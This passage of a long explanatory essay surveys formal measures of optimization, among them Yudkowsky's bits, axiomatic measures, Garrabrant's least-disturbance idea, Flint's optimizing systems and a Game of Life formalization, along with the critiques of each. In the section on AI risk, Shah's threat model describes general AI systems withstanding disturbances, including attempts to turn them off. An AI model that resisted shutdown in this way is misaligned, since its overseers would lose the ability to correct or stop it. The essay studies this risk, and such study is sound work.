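In the comments, however, Wentworth also claimed that compression makes it meaningful to call changes large or small. A critic had described a world of 2¹⁰⁰ states in which someone dislikes a random quarter and likes the rest. Reaching a liked state narrows the possibilities from 100 bits to 99.58, no matter how much the person cares. Wentworth considered this a feature because it correctly shows that the target is easy to hit. But Yudkowsky's measure already counts the size of the target, and the code lengths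 still depend on the multiplier.

Another commenter thought the multiplier could have a physical meaning. A real system tends to favour better options but doesn't always pick the best one, and the scale of its utilities could represent how large a difference between options has to be before the system acts on it. Nobody in the discussion could say how to find that scale.

### Six requirements

*Optimisation Measures* stopped testing candidates one by one and stated what any candidate should satisfy. The score may depend on the baseline distribution, the distribution that the action leads to, and the utility function. It has to meet six formal requirements:

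1. *Continuity.* A small change in any of the three inputs makes only a small change in the score.
2. *Invariance under positive scaling.* Multiplying all the utilities by the same positive number doesn't change the score.
3. *Invariance under translation.* Adding a constant to all the utilities doesn't change it either.
4. *Zero for unchanged expected utility.* An action that leaves expected utility where it was scores zero.
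5. *Strict monotonicity.* An action with a higher expected utility gets a higher score.
6. *Convex-linearity.* If a coin toss decides between two actions, the score is the average of their scores, weighted by the odds of the coin.

The convex-linearity requirement comes from the analogy with Shannon and makes the measure an average over single outcomes, as entropy is. A seventh, informal requirement is that the measure be "interesting and not weird". "Not weird" rules out sensitivity to impossible outcomes, and "interesting" means that the measure should lead to insights that are hard to reach by thinking about utilities directly.

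Yudkowsky's measure meets the second, third and sixth requirements. It fails the fourth because doing nothing scores 0.723 bits in the example, and the fifth because B beats A. It also fails continuity. The best outcome, which has a utility of 4, scores 1.585 bits when the middle outcome has a utility of 3.999, but 0.585 bits when the middle outcome's utility is also 4. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel didn't consider this a flaw because the measure was designed for orderings.

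### Why only expected utility is left

Their first proposition describes every measure that satisfies the six requirements. Each one has the form

OP = c × (expected utility with the action − expected utility of the baseline)

where c is a positive number that may depend on the baseline and the utility function but not on the action.

The proof starts from convex-linearity, which makes an action's score the probability-weighted average of the scores of its possible outcomes. The outcome scores therefore act as a utility function. Strict monotonicity makes this new utility function rank all gambles in the same order as the original. By a theorem of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, two utility functions that rank all gambles the same way can differ only by a positive multiplier and an added constant. The fourth requirement, that the baseline score zero, fixes the constant. Only the multiplier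 remains, and the two invariance requirements make it adjust when someone rescales the utilities.

A simple measure in this family divides the change in expected utility by the gap between the best and worst utilities. A then scores 1/6 and B scores −1/12. (The sample formula in *Optimisation Measures* instead divides by the difference in utility between two fixed outcomes, which gives the wrong sign if the second outcome is better.) Changing c changes both scores, but A's gain is always twice the size of B's loss. Such a measure is no more useful than expected utility for choosing between actions.

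The requirements are consistent only if they exclude total indifference. Someone's utilities can shrink towards zero without changing their preferences, so the score must stay constant as they shrink. When the utilities reach zero, the person is indifferent to everything and the fourth requirement makes the score jump to zero, which breaks continuity.

MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel called the proposition "moderately strong evidence" that no measure can meet both the six requirements and the seventh, but they left open the possibility of a clever choice of c. A commenter on their first post had already suggested one, which counts how many standard deviations an action raises utility above the baseline average. By this count, A scores 0.39 and B scores −0.20. Impossible outcomes don't affect the score because they don't change the baseline's average or spread. The measure is undefined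 only if utility doesn't vary under the baseline.

The measure seems more useful than a pessimistic reading of the proposition suggests. Researchers in medicine and psychology use much the same quantity to compare treatments whose results come in different units. It adds nothing to what was already known about which action is better, but it puts unrelated tasks on a common scale. Whether that scale is useful depends on whether a standard deviation means something similar in each task, which the axioms can't determine.

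### Garrabrant's least disturbance

Scott Garrabrant, a mathematician who works on the theory of agents, suggested giving up convex-linearity. His idea, which *Optimisation Measures* develops, starts by measuring an action's disturbance, which is how far the action moves the world from the baseline, regardless of any goal. The optimization in an action is then the smallest disturbance that would have done at least as well. Any disturbance beyond this counts as wasted motion.

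With KL divergence as the measure of disturbance, the formula for an action that raises expected utility is

OP = the minimum of KL(p‖p′) over all distributions p′ whose expected utility is at least the action's

where p is the baseline. For A, the search covers every distribution over the three outcomes with an expected utility of at least 3. The nearest to the baseline gives the worst outcome a probability of 1/6, the middle one 1/3 and the best one 1/2. Its expected utility is exactly 3, and it gets there by moving half the probability of the worst outcome to the best. The divergence is 1/3 × log₂ 2 + 1/3 × log₂ 1 + 1/3 × log₂ (2/3), or about 0.138 bits.

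B lowers expected utility, so this formula gives it a score of zero. To get negative scores, MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel added a second rule, which measures a loss as the smallest divergence between the action's distribution and one with an expected utility at least as high as the baseline's. For B, the nearest such distribution gives the worst outcome a probability of 5/12, the middle one zero and the best one 7/12. Its expected utility is 7/3. The divergence is 1/2 × log₂ (6/5) + 1/2 × log₂ (6/7), or about 0.020 bits, so B scores −0.020.

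They meant this rule for accidental damage. For deliberate sabotage, they suggested using the smallest disturbance of the baseline that does at least as badly, which would give B about −0.026 bits.

| Measure | A | Doing nothing | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | 3 | 2.33 | 2 |
| Yudkowsky's measure (bits) | 0.585 | 0.723 | 0.792 |
| Share of utility above the worst outcome (bits) | 0 | 0.269 | 0.404 |
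| Altair's 2012 formula, for a single action | 0.286 | 0 | −0.143 |
| Standard deviations above the baseline | 0.392 | 0 | −0.196 |
| Garrabrant's measure (bits) | 0.138 | 0 | −0.020 |

Garrabrant's measure puts A, inaction and B in the right order, and it responds to the size of utility differences. If the middle outcome has utility 1 instead of 3, always getting it is worse than doing nothing, and A's score falls to −0.36 bits. Yudkowsky's measure still gives A 0.585 bits, because the ranking of the outcomes hasn't changed.

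The example also shows a drawback of dropping convex-linearity. Tossing a fair coin to choose between A and B gives an expected utility of 2.5. This policy scores about 0.007 bits on Garrabrant's measure, whereas the average of the scores for A and B is 0.059. A policy's score therefore can't be calculated by scoring each outcome and averaging. In the analogy with Shannon, the measure resembles entropy but has no counterpart to the information in a single outcome. Someone who knows a policy's probabilities can score the policy, but nobody can use the measure to say how many bits went into one finished chess game.

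#### Two weaknesses

MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel described the measure as interesting and "not obviously weird", but it has two odd features. The first is that when one outcome is better than all the others, any action that guarantees it gets an infinite score. The only distribution as good as always reaching the best outcome is the one that always reaches it, and KL(p‖p′) is infinite whenever p′ rules out something that the baseline allows. A device that always puts the counter on square 8 would score infinity instead of three bits, as would one that always turns up the better side of a coin. Armstrong's attempt to treat gambles as outcomes had led to the same problem.

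The second is the sensitivity to impossible outcomes that "not weird" was supposed to exclude. Suppose we add a fourth outcome with a utility of 1,000 and zero probability under both the baseline and A. The distributions in Garrabrant's search can still give it positive probability. Moving less than a tenth of a percent of the probability to it raises expected utility to 3, and A's score drops from 0.138 bits to below 0.001.

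Both problems disappear if the divergence runs the other way, from p′ to p. A guaranteed best outcome then scores −log₂ of its baseline probability, as in Yudkowsky's measure. The imaginary jackpot has no effect, because a distribution that uses it is now infinitely far from the baseline, and A scores about 0.123 bits. But an action that does better than anything the baseline allows gets an infinite score, so the measure can't rank two such actions and fails strict monotonicity. *Optimisation Measures* mentions that KL divergence is only one possible notion of disturbance.

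### Difficulty or desirability

A commenter questioned the fourth and fifth requirements. Suppose someone who wants to maximize their income can either take a menial job or rob a person at gunpoint and get away with it. If the job pays more, strict monotonicity gives it the higher score, even though the robbery seems much harder. The commenter asked why the robbery should require less optimization power.

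The reply in the thread was that one may want to credit only useful optimization. If the robber neither enjoys robbing people nor makes much money from it, the feat is less impressive. How good a result is may also indicate how many options the person had, but its difficulty doesn't, because people don't usually aim for difficulty. A participant agreed that the two requirements could probably be dropped, but only if someone first explained what the measure was meant to capture. The lack of such an explanation may be the project's main problem. Yudkowsky's measure was about hitting a small target, and the fourth and fifth requirements replace that with how much an action improves things, for which expected utility was already the standard measure. Garrabrant's proposal brings some of the difficulty back, but only as much as the easiest route to the same expected utility would have involved.

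A commenter also questioned the invariance requirements in the discussion of *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, imagining two agents that are identical except that one has an easy goal and the other an impossible one. On a universal scale, the two would have to score equally, because they are the same machine, or the first would have to score higher, because it succeeds. Another participant replied that the agent with the easy task would probably have more optimization power and that comparisons between goals can be unfair, but still wanted a score that doesn't change when someone rescales one agent's utilities. That is reasonable, but an invariant score is less useful if people shouldn't use it to compare agents with different goals, because they can compare agents with the same goal by fixing any unit they like.

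### Several steps in a row

Shannon also required that the information in two independent events be the sum of the information in each. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel expected a similar rule for optimization to be the most interesting continuation of their work, but they hadn't worked one out. They thought the exponential growth Altair wanted might follow from such a rule. One version of the rule would require that when the world goes from one distribution to a second and then to a third, the scores for the two steps add up to the score for the whole change.

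Garrabrant's measure fails this test even in a world with two outcomes. If one optimizer raises the chance of the better outcome from 1/2 to 3/4 and another then raises it to 7/8, their scores are 0.208 and 0.083 bits, a total of 0.291. A single optimizer that goes straight from 1/2 to 7/8 scores 0.596, about twice as much for the same final result. Gains in expected utility add up if every step uses the same unit. The standard-deviation version fails because its unit changes with each new baseline.

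The second post describes its results as "negative evidence" about whether the information-theoretic approach is fruitful. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel give three reasons the project might have been misguided. Utility functions may already be the right formal concept, leaving nothing further to derive from them. Optimization may be about orderings, as Altair holds, in which case utilities were the wrong starting point. Or the analogy with Shannon may have put form ahead of substance, and finding a good measure may require a specific use that shows when a candidate fails. The third reason looks the strongest, because Shannon's theory answered an engineering question, how many bits a message needs, while the 2023 posts had no comparable question and all their numbers come from invented examples.

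They said they didn't plan to continue for the time being and invited others to take over. MacDermott later worked on a score for how goal-directed a system's behaviour is, which is a different quantity. The nearest thing to a continuation came in 2024 from the AI Safety Camp, a research programme. *Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* starts from orderings, the alternative in the second reason. When results are uncertain, though, ranks alone can't determine which option is better, as with A and B in the three-outcome example. The post proposes giving each state a number, such as Altair's version of Yudkowsky's bits, and preferring the agent with the highest expected total. Optimizing then becomes maximizing an expected value again. The post also suggests looking for conditions under which an ordering of states is enough to rank whole histories, at least approximately, without assigning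 numbers.

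## Flint's definition of an optimizing system

The measures described so far score results. A counter resting on square 7 scores two bits whether it would roll back there after a knock or fall into the pit at the lightest touch. Alex Flint's definition in *The ground of optimization* (2020) distinguishes these cases. Flint defines an *optimizing system* as one that tends to move towards a small set of target configurations from anywhere in a larger set, called the basin of attraction, and still does so when disturbed along the way.

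Flint's first example is a short program that finds the square root of two. It starts with a guess of 1.0 and repeatedly moves the guess in the direction that reduces (x² − 2)², which is zero when x is the root. If someone uses a debugger to overwrite the guess while the program is running, the program continues from the new number and still reaches the root. Most programs would crash or give a wrong answer after such a change to a central variable.

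Flint puts every number the computer can store in the basin, but the basin for the code printed in the essay is smaller. Each step of that code multiplies the guess by 1.008 − 0.004x². Any start between 0 and about 15.9 leads to the root. A start of −1 leads to minus the root, and so does a start of 20, because the first step overshoots to −11.84. Beyond about 22.4 in either direction, the guesses alternate in sign and grow in size at every step until the program fails. This doesn't undermine the definition, since Flint stresses that every basin ends somewhere. He says a system "dies" when it leaves its basin, and he describes an existential catastrophe as life on Earth leaving its own.

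Flint notes that a target set is what dynamical systems theory already calls an attractor. Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher whose critique of the essay won a prize in LessWrong's *2020 Review*, argued that this makes the clause about disturbances redundant. A disturbance just puts the system in a different state, and if that state is in the basin, the system will converge anyway.

That is right for a single disturbance, but not always for repeated ones. On the track of eight squares, a counter on square 4 needs three steps to reach square 7. If someone pushes it back to 4 after every second step, it stays in the basin but never reaches square 7. The clause therefore adds something when disturbances are repeated, but then someone has to specify how often they occur.

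### The system includes what it changes

Flint's second example is a sealed chamber containing builders, food, beds, a power supply, materials and a blueprint. Its contents tend towards a state with a house in it. If an intruder takes down some walls at night, the builders rebuild them the next day. The optimizing system is everything in the chamber, including the house, just as in the first example it is the whole physical computer and not only the number that improves.

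One reason for this choice is that many systems have no separate optimizer. A tree regrows lost branches, and can sprout a new trunk if someone cuts the old one at the base, but no part of it does the growing for the rest. DNA isn't a separate optimizer either, because every cell has a copy, damage to a few copies hardly matters, and a strand of DNA can do nothing without the cell around it. Natural selection produced the seed, but it isn't located anywhere on the plot where the tree stands.

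Another reason comes from a puzzle that Daniel Filan had raised against Yudkowsky's definition. A person without a working liver can't earn money, so Filan asked whether the liver is optimizing the person's income. Flint replies that the question has no answer in general, just as nobody can say whether the planet or the star does the orbiting. Filan, commenting on the essay, thought the answer was no, though he would call a liver an optimizer of the things livers regulate.

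Flint's definition applies to the whole system, so nobody has to imagine the world with the agent deleted, which is the difficulty Demski found in Yudkowsky's measure. But because it applies only to the whole system, a developer can't use it to determine whether one model is the dangerous part of a larger system.

### Comparing systems

Flint works through a range of examples, and the main ones come out as follows.

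| System | Proposed target | Disturbances it recovers from | Flint's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square-root program | The guess equals the root | A new value for the guess | Optimizing |
| Ball in a valley | Ball at the bottom | Changes of position or speed | Optimizing, weakly |
| Ball in a valley with a robot to help it down | Ball at the bottom | Also a barrier in the ball's way | Optimizing, more strongly |
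| Builders in a chamber | House that matches the blueprint | Missing walls, scattered materials | Optimizing |
| Tree on fertile ground | Fully grown tree | Lost leaves and branches, a cut trunk | Optimizing |
| Moving billiard balls | One final arrangement | None | Not optimizing |
| Satellite | Its original orbit | None | Not optimizing |

*Robustness* covers both how many kinds of disturbance a system can absorb and how large they can be. The robot makes the system more robust because it can lift the ball over an obstacle that would stop it from rolling. But Flint also observes that one flipped bit in the robot's code might disable it, whereas hardly any microscopic change would stop a ball from rolling. He gives no rule for weighing these two kinds of disturbance against each other, so his ranking of the two systems rests on judgment.

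Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, made a similar point in the comments. A tiny physical change, such as flicking a switch, can stop a powerful AI. Ngo argued that an interesting scale for the size of disturbances would require knowing which part of the system does the optimizing, an idea Flint wanted to avoid. Ngo preferred to define optimization by the computation inside a system.

*Duality* is the extent to which a system divides into a part that optimizes and a part being optimized. A robot moving a vase is highly dualistic and a tree isn't. Flint noticed that dualistic systems tend to tolerate changes to the part being optimized, such as the vase, but break when someone tampers with the part that optimizes, such as the robot. A commenter replied that a well-designed AI would survive a failed server or a corrupted disk and still be the part that optimizes. Flint agreed that duality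 was therefore a poor test for whether a system contains an AI.

*Retargetability* is whether a microscopic change can give the system a different target set while leaving it an optimizing system. Changing a few memory cells can make the robot carry the vase somewhere else, but no comparable change makes a ball roll to a new place. The tree is in between, because changing the shape of its leaves would require editing the DNA in all of its cells. Flint suggested that retargetable systems might be close to what people mean by agents. Retargetability also lets people choose where a system ends up.

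### Recovery and improbability

Yudkowsky's measure and Flint's test can disagree in either direction. A counter that lands on square 8 by luck scores three bits, but it isn't part of an optimizing system if nothing would return it there after it was moved. A ball at the bottom of a valley passes Flint's test, yet it scores zero bits if the baseline includes the valley, because the ball was going to end up there anyway. In Altair's *Draft*, space probes land on a planet hidden by fog and cluster at the bottoms of craters. The clustering is surprising only to an observer who doesn't know about the craters, whereas Flint's test gives the same result whether or not the observer knows about them.

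*Bridging Expected Utility Maximization and Optimization* (2022), a report from a summer research project, nevertheless concludes that the two definitions are roughly equivalent under certain assumptions. A system follows only one path, so it never visits most of the states in its basin. Two of the four researchers hold that such unrealized possibilities exist only relative to somebody's model of the world. If they are right, Flint's definition depends on an observer as much as Yudkowsky's does.

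This seems to go too far for many of the examples. Anyone can run the square-root program from a hundred different guesses and see where it ends up. The experimenter chooses the guesses but doesn't decide the results. The requirement that the target set be small is harder to define without an observer.

#### Small compared with what?

There is no standard way to measure the size of a set of states for an arbitrary system. *Bridging Expected Utility Maximization and Optimization* considers measuring size by probability, so that a small target is an unlikely one. But once an observer knows an optimizer is at work, the target becomes likely and is no longer small. A reader proposed using the probability the target would have without any agent. The reply was that this requires a principled way to work out what would happen without the agent, which is Demski's difficulty again.

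Another reader proposed entropy, which would fall as the optimizer narrowed down the final state. But the usual formula for the entropy of a continuous quantity depends on the units. If a ball is equally likely to stop anywhere along one metre, the entropy of its position is 0 bits when position is measured in metres and about 6.6 bits when it is measured in centimetres.

Flint suggested judging the degree of optimization by the size of the target relative to the basin. In the comments on Flint's essay, Adam Gleave showed that this ratio can change even when the task gets no harder. Suppose a program only sets a variable to zero, repeatedly. The target is one value, and the basin is every value the variable could hold, so the basin is 256 times larger than the target with an 8-bit variable and 2⁶⁴ times larger with a 64-bit variable. In a related example, Gleave adds dummy variables to a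 system. *Bridging Expected Utility Maximization and Optimization* responds that an observer has no reason to include them. That answer works for pointless additions, but it doesn't settle how large a variable an ordinary program ought to have.

#### Choosing the target

Whether a system counts as optimizing also depends on the chosen target. Flint says a billiard table is not an optimizing system because moving one ball in mid-play changes where all the balls stop. A researcher at the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory replied that, without friction, all the balls would eventually fall into the pockets, so one could treat that outcome as the target and friction as a disturbance.

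With friction kept in the example, an even simpler target is the set of all arrangements in which the balls are at rest. The table reaches this set from any starting arrangement and after any nudge. The final arrangement varies, but so does the final shape of a tree, and Flint counts a tree as an optimizing system.

The satellite is equally hard to classify. The Johns Hopkins researcher pointed out that thin air and sunlight gradually slow real satellites, so one in low orbit is an optimizing system whose target is wreckage on the ground. If the satellite has a thruster that corrects its course, the target is the orbit and the air is a disturbance. Flint's essay is inconsistent here too, because Flint later uses a satellite to illustrate a limit cycle, a loop that a system settles into, and counts the states in the loop as targets. Flint's original verdict, that a satellite in orbit is not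 an optimizing system, is better for an ideal orbit, because nothing draws a displaced satellite back to its old path.

One commenter concluded that whether a system counts as optimizing depends largely on whether a set of end states feels like a natural group to the observer. The definition might avoid this by ranking states instead of choosing a target. Ngo recommended a ranking, partly because someone who wants to travel as fast as possible isn't aiming for a particular end state. Flint worried that any system would count as optimizing under some ranking. Ngo offered a counterexample, a rock in a box in an otherwise empty universe. If someone moves the rock out of the box, it stays where it was put, so if a ranking places one position above the other, the rock shows no tendency to move to the higher-ranked one. Flint came to think that a definition based on rankings was possible, but that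 it would need a measure of how tightly the ranking constrains the system.

### Heat

A metal bar left alone evens out in temperature from almost any starting pattern of hot and cold. A commenter asked whether this makes the bar an optimizing system and, if so, whether every isolated object is one, since isolated objects tend towards higher entropy. In physics, a high-entropy state is one that very many arrangements of particles produce, such as gas spread evenly through a room.

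The largest version of this case is the whole universe. Flint says it doesn't qualify as an optimizing system, or is only an extremely weak one, because almost every possible arrangement of matter is already close to maximum entropy, so the target would be nearly as large as the basin. The Johns Hopkins researcher drew the opposite conclusion, that a system which gets nearly everything into its target is a strong optimizer.

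A more serious objection is that closed physical systems would not meet the definition at all. A commenter argued that if entropy never falls in a closed system, no such system can move from a large basin to a smaller target. A mushroom growing in a sealed box looks like optimization, as a tree does, but the commenter reckoned that the atoms can form the grown mushroom and its surroundings in far more ways than they can form the original soil and spores.

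Classical mechanics supports the objection. By Liouville's theorem, any set of exact states of an isolated system keeps the same volume as the system evolves, so a large set can't flow into a small one. When a ball settles at the bottom of a valley, the target is small only if we track the ball and ignore the atoms in the ground. The ball's energy goes into the ground as heat, and tiny differences in the atoms' motion preserve the differences between starting points.

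Flint offers two refinements for a related problem: everything in a sealed chamber eventually decays. One assumes an outside source of power, and the other applies the definition only up to a chosen time. Under the first, the system is almost no longer closed, and it would be fully open if heat could also leave. A system that sheds heat can have a small target. If the system can't shed heat, someone has to specify which variables count, as Flint does in practice when he describes a ball by its position and speed.

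Dovetail takes a position close to the second refinement. Its page *Defining optimization* deals with ergodic systems, whose paths eventually spread out over the whole space of states. Such a system cannot stay in a small target set forever, so the page treats optimization as something that can happen temporarily. It also extends the group's verdict on the ball in a valley to simple attractors in general. Altair explains in *About this wiki* that such statements are the group's opinions.

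Dovetail's page *Optimization* lists robustness and retargetability among the measures for systems that contain a distinct optimizer. But Flint applies both dimensions to whole systems, including ones without a distinct optimizer, such as the tree.

### Answers in one step

John Wentworth's main objection was that the definition requires optimization to happen over time. Some methods don't approach their answer gradually. To minimize x² − 6x + 5, a program can set the slope, 2x − 6, to zero and solve for x = 3. It makes no series of guesses that someone could disturb, and if someone overwrites the finished answer, the wrong number stays there. A program that reaches 3 by small steps does recover from a disturbance while it is running, so it fits the definition and the first program doesn't, even though both solve the same problem.

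The one-step program could count as an optimizing system if we look at the memory cell that will hold its answer, since that cell ends up containing 3 whatever it contained before. But Gleave's program, which only writes zeros, would then count too.

The objection also applies outside programming. A gunner can calculate an angle and hit a small target with a shell that can't be corrected in flight. Flint could reply that the gunner would correct the next shot, but the gunner doesn't need a next shot if the first one hits.

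Wentworth added that many algorithms combine both methods. Standard algorithms for finding eigenvalues, numbers that characterize a matrix, break the problem into smaller ones and solve each by repeated improvement, but the overall procedure doesn't improve anything step by step. He suspected that much reasoning works like this. In an AI built that way, giving every small optimizer the right target might not give the whole system the right one. Flint said he would like to write a post about the one-step case. Another participant thought the definition needed only a slight extension to cover systems that rely entirely on an internal model instead of trying things out.

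### AI risk without intentions

Kosoy's larger complaint was that the definition leaves out learning. On her account, an agent can steer a whole class of possible worlds towards an outcome without knowing in advance which of them it is in, whereas a ball in a valley reaches the bottom only in a world with that valley. She also argued that people who worried about "optimization risks" in general would have to include pandemics, since bacteria optimize for infection, and runaway warming, which optimizes for higher temperatures. Those dangers, in her view, need quite different solutions from those for AI risk.

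Flint had already conceded something similar in reply to Ngo, who asked about a black hole at the centre of a galaxy. The black hole qualifies as an optimizing system, so Flint said that his definition was not yet a good account of agency. In the essay, he places optimizing systems between AI services in general and agents with goals. Kosoy pointed out that his example for this middle category is a tree, which isn't an AI, and she doubted that the category contains any AI systems. The definition still works as a description of convergence despite her objection, but convergence alone doesn't seem enough to identify the systems that worry people.

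Rohin Shah, who wrote a newsletter on alignment research, examined how much of the argument for AI risk can be made in Flint's terms. He defined a *task* as an environment together with a target set. An object solves the task if adding it to the environment creates an optimizing system for that target. It does the task better if the system converges faster or withstands more disturbances, and it is more generally intelligent if it can solve a larger and more varied set of tasks.

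The argument for risk is that people will use increasingly general AI systems for economically valuable tasks, and that these systems will withstand more and more disturbances, possibly including attempts to turn them off. Eventually one of them might form a strong optimizing system for a target that nobody wanted. The argument doesn't require the AI to maximize a utility function, which Shah counted as an advantage. Flint added that the object should manage each task in a reasonably broad range of environments. This requirement partly supplies Kosoy's missing ingredient, but it doesn't specify how the object finds out which environment it is in.

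Shah's first attempt was too broad because it included cases such as an accounting program, which forms an optimizing system for correct accounts when an accountant uses it. He thought one might exclude such cases by requiring the system to withstand any change in the behaviour of the people in it.

Shah couldn't restate two alignment concepts in Flint's terms. The first was *intent alignment*, the aim of building an AI that is trying to do what its user wants. Flint's terms describe what happens and leave out motives, goals and trying, which Shah considered a real drawback. The second was *outer alignment*, which is about giving an AI the right objective in training, but Shah took the difficulty as a sign that this concept may matter less than people think. Flint suggested that an intent-aligned AI might be one that reaches the user's goal in most harmless environments but can fail after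 an unlikely mistake. He acknowledged that this missed the spirit of intent alignment, which involves looking inside the AI to understand its goals.

### Estimating a basin

Neither Flint's essay nor the comments on it give a number for the basin or the robustness of any system. Dozens of later posts link to the essay, but none of their titles mentions such an estimate for a real or trained system. One of these posts applies the definition to Conway's Game of Life, a simulated grid of cells.

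This partly reflects how researchers in the area work. Dovetail's *Our research agenda* is based on a bet that mathematics, more than experiments on existing models, can reveal how strong an optimizer a system is. In *Agent foundations* (2025), Altair wrote that he couldn't usefully experiment on current AI models because they don't display the phenomenon he wants to understand. A critic replied that people and current models are both agents to some degree, and that there is little reason to trust a theory when it is applied to future AI if it explains nothing about either. That criticism has some merit here, because *My research agenda in agent foundations* includes the question of how to tell whether a machine-learning system is or contains an optimizer.

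Researchers in other fields can estimate the size of a basin. In 2013 Peter Menck and colleagues, who study networks such as power grids, proposed *basin stability*. To estimate it, they start a simulated system from many randomly disturbed states and record the share of runs that return to the desired state. With 500 runs, the standard error is at most about 2.2 percentage points, however many variables the system has.

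The same calculation works for Flint's square-root program, and here it needs no simulation. If a disturbance sets the guess to a random number between 0 and 10, the program practically always returns to the root. If the range is −10 to 10, it returns half the time, and if the range is −100 to 100, about 11% of the time. These are ordinary success rates, useful only to someone who knows which disturbances to expect.

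## Testing Flint's definition in Conway's Game of Life

The mathematician John Conway's Game of Life, first published in 1970, is a simulated world on an infinite grid of square cells. Each cell is alive or dead and has eight neighbours. At every step, a dead cell with exactly three live neighbours comes alive, a live cell with two or three live neighbours stays alive, and every other cell dies or stays dead. The starting board and these rules determine every later step.

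Many small patterns have names. A *block* is four live cells in a two-by-two square and never changes. A *glider* has five live cells and moves one square diagonally every four steps. An *eater* has seven live cells and can destroy a glider that runs into it, then return to its original shape.

In *Optimization Concepts in the Game of Life* (2021), Victoria Krakovna and Ramana Kumar, then researchers at DeepMind, used Life to give exact definitions of Flint's ideas of robustness and retargetability. Most practical work on AI draws a boundary in advance between an agent and its environment. Krakovna and Kumar doubted that anyone could enforce such a boundary on very capable systems, or on agents that arise unplanned. Life has no built-in boundary, because an agent would consist of the same cells as everything around it. It is also deterministic and simple enough for the definitions to be explicit.

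### From patterns to robustness

A *pattern* is a complete state of the board, with every cell either alive or dead. The agent is a pattern with finitely many live cells, and the environment, or *context*, is also a pattern. A *mask* marks the cells that the agent takes over. By default it covers the agent's live cells and every cell that touches them. *Instantiation* combines an agent p and a context c into one pattern, taking the cells under the mask from p and all other cells from c.

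This gives a precise meaning to asking what the same agent would do elsewhere, although someone still has to choose which cells make up the agent. The mask is used only to set up the first board.

A *property* is a set of boards, corresponding to Flint's target set. A run of Life *achieves* a property if it reaches any board in the set. A pattern p is *robust* for a property P within a set of contexts C if, for every context in C, the run that starts from p combined with that context achieves P. For example, let P contain only the board with a lone eater, and let C contain boards with one glider approaching the eater's position on a suitable path. Every such run ends with the eater alone, so the eater is robust for P within C.

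The *basin of attraction* of a pattern and a property is the largest set of contexts within which the pattern is robust for that property. The *minimal property* is the smallest property for which a pattern is robust within a given set of contexts. For the eater and its gliders, the minimal property contains a single board. Krakovna and Kumar relate the minimal property to a system's behavioural objective, which is the goal the system appears to have, judging by what it does in a range of situations.

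A pattern is *retargetable* for a set of properties if, for each property, a small change makes the pattern robust for that property within the same set of contexts. One example is a glider gun, which keeps producing gliders. Rotating the gun sends them into a different quarter of the board. The rotation moves most of the gun's cells, but it is a small change if size means the length of the change's description. Another example is a Life pattern that works as a computer, where changing the input changes the result. But a context that alters the input also alters the target, so retargetability may reduce robustness. Krakovna and Kumar left open the extent of this trade-off.

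### A block by hand

If a block loses one cell, the empty place has three live neighbours, so the cell comes back at the next step. The other three cells have two live neighbours each and survive. No other dead cell touches all three of them, so nothing else appears.

Adding a live cell against the right side of an intact block, level with its top row, destroys the block. In the first step, the block's two right-hand cells die because each has four live neighbours, and two new cells come alive. This leaves the number of live cells at five, and it then falls to three, two and zero over the next three steps.

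Changing any other single cell gives one of the results below.

| Cell that changes | Number of such cells | Final result |
|---|---|---|
| One of the block's own cells | 4 | Block |
| Touching a side of the block | 8 | Empty board |
| Touching only a corner | 4 | Boat, a stable five-cell pattern |
| Across a one-cell gap, level with the block | 8 | Beehive, a stable six-cell pattern |
| Across a one-cell gap, one row or column out of line | 8 | Empty board |
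| Any other cell | All the rest | Block |

So 28 single-cell changes turn the block into something else, the same number that Vidunas and Vaicekauskas (2025), in *Conway's game "Life" perturbed*, report.

The share of changes that the block survives depends on how much of the board the experimenter includes. In the six-by-six square centred on the block, it survives 8 of 36 changes, or 22%. It survives 72% in a ten-by-ten square and 99.7% in a hundred-by-hundred square, because the additional cells are too far away to affect it.

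The formal definition also leaves out some of these changes. The default mask covers the block and the twelve cells around it, so no context can begin with a cell missing from the block or a live cell touching the block. Krakovna and Kumar preferred disturbances from within the world, such as a glider that arrives later. They left outside interference during a run to an alternative definition, and thought some of it probably has no equivalent within the game. The 2021 definition therefore doesn't directly test the block's ability to regrow a deleted cell, which is robustness in Flint's sense.

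### The verdicts and their corrections

Krakovna and Kumar paired Life patterns with Flint's examples before they stated the definitions. They compared the block to a bottle cap and judged that it is not an optimizing system, because it merely persists and is easy to disrupt. The glider is not an optimizing system either because, like a satellite, it doesn't return to its original path after being deflected. The eater is an optimizing system because it ends up in the same state from a variety of starting boards, like a ball in a valley. A hypothetical mobile eater that searched for patterns to consume would be more robust, like the ball with a robot to help it.

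The post originally classified the empty board as an optimizing system. If someone adds one live cell or two neighbouring ones, they die and the board is empty again. The target is a single board, and many boards lead to it. But the same argument applies to any finite pattern, because stray cells also die in the empty space around a block or a glider. Krakovna and Kumar noticed this while answering comments and added a correction calling a criterion that every finite pattern meets "not very interesting".

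One commenter was willing to accept the result, arguing that if two planets far from Earth are about to collide, the universe as a whole tends towards their collision whatever people on Earth do. The commenter suggested treating regions that can't affect each other in time as independent optimizing systems, so the empty space where a stray cell dies would be separate from a distant eater. This explains why every finite pattern passes, but empty space still counts as an optimizing system.

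The original post also wrongly said that the eater absorbed any spaceship (a moving pattern) that travelled towards it. A reader objected that it absorbs only gliders on a specific diagonal, perhaps only in a certain phase of their cycle. According to the glossary Life Lexicon, the ordinary eater can also consume lightweight and middleweight spaceships, but not the heavyweight one. The reader was right, though, that the path matters. A larger eater can absorb gliders on four adjacent paths and, according to Life Lexicon's *eater2 (2)*, can survive a glider in a position that would destroy the ordinary one. The corrected post mentions only gliders "traveling in the direction of the eater", which is still too broad.

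The same reader found that the post had wrongly limited the basin of attraction to boards with approaching spaceships. Many other patterns die out on their own, so boards that contain them also belong to the basin. The post now describes the basin as larger than the set of glider boards but doesn't say what else it includes.

Another example places a still life (a pattern that never changes) in contexts made of other still lifes that don't overlap with it, and assumes the combined board is also a still life. This needs a further condition, because if two blocks are one empty column apart and one row out of line, a dead cell between them has three live neighbours and comes alive.

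#### The missing measure of size

The definition of robustness is exact once someone specifies a pattern, a property and a set of contexts. But it doesn't determine whether the pattern is an optimizing system. Krakovna and Kumar wrote that a pattern seems more like an optimizing system when the set of contexts is larger and the property is smaller, but they found no clearly correct way to measure the size of either.

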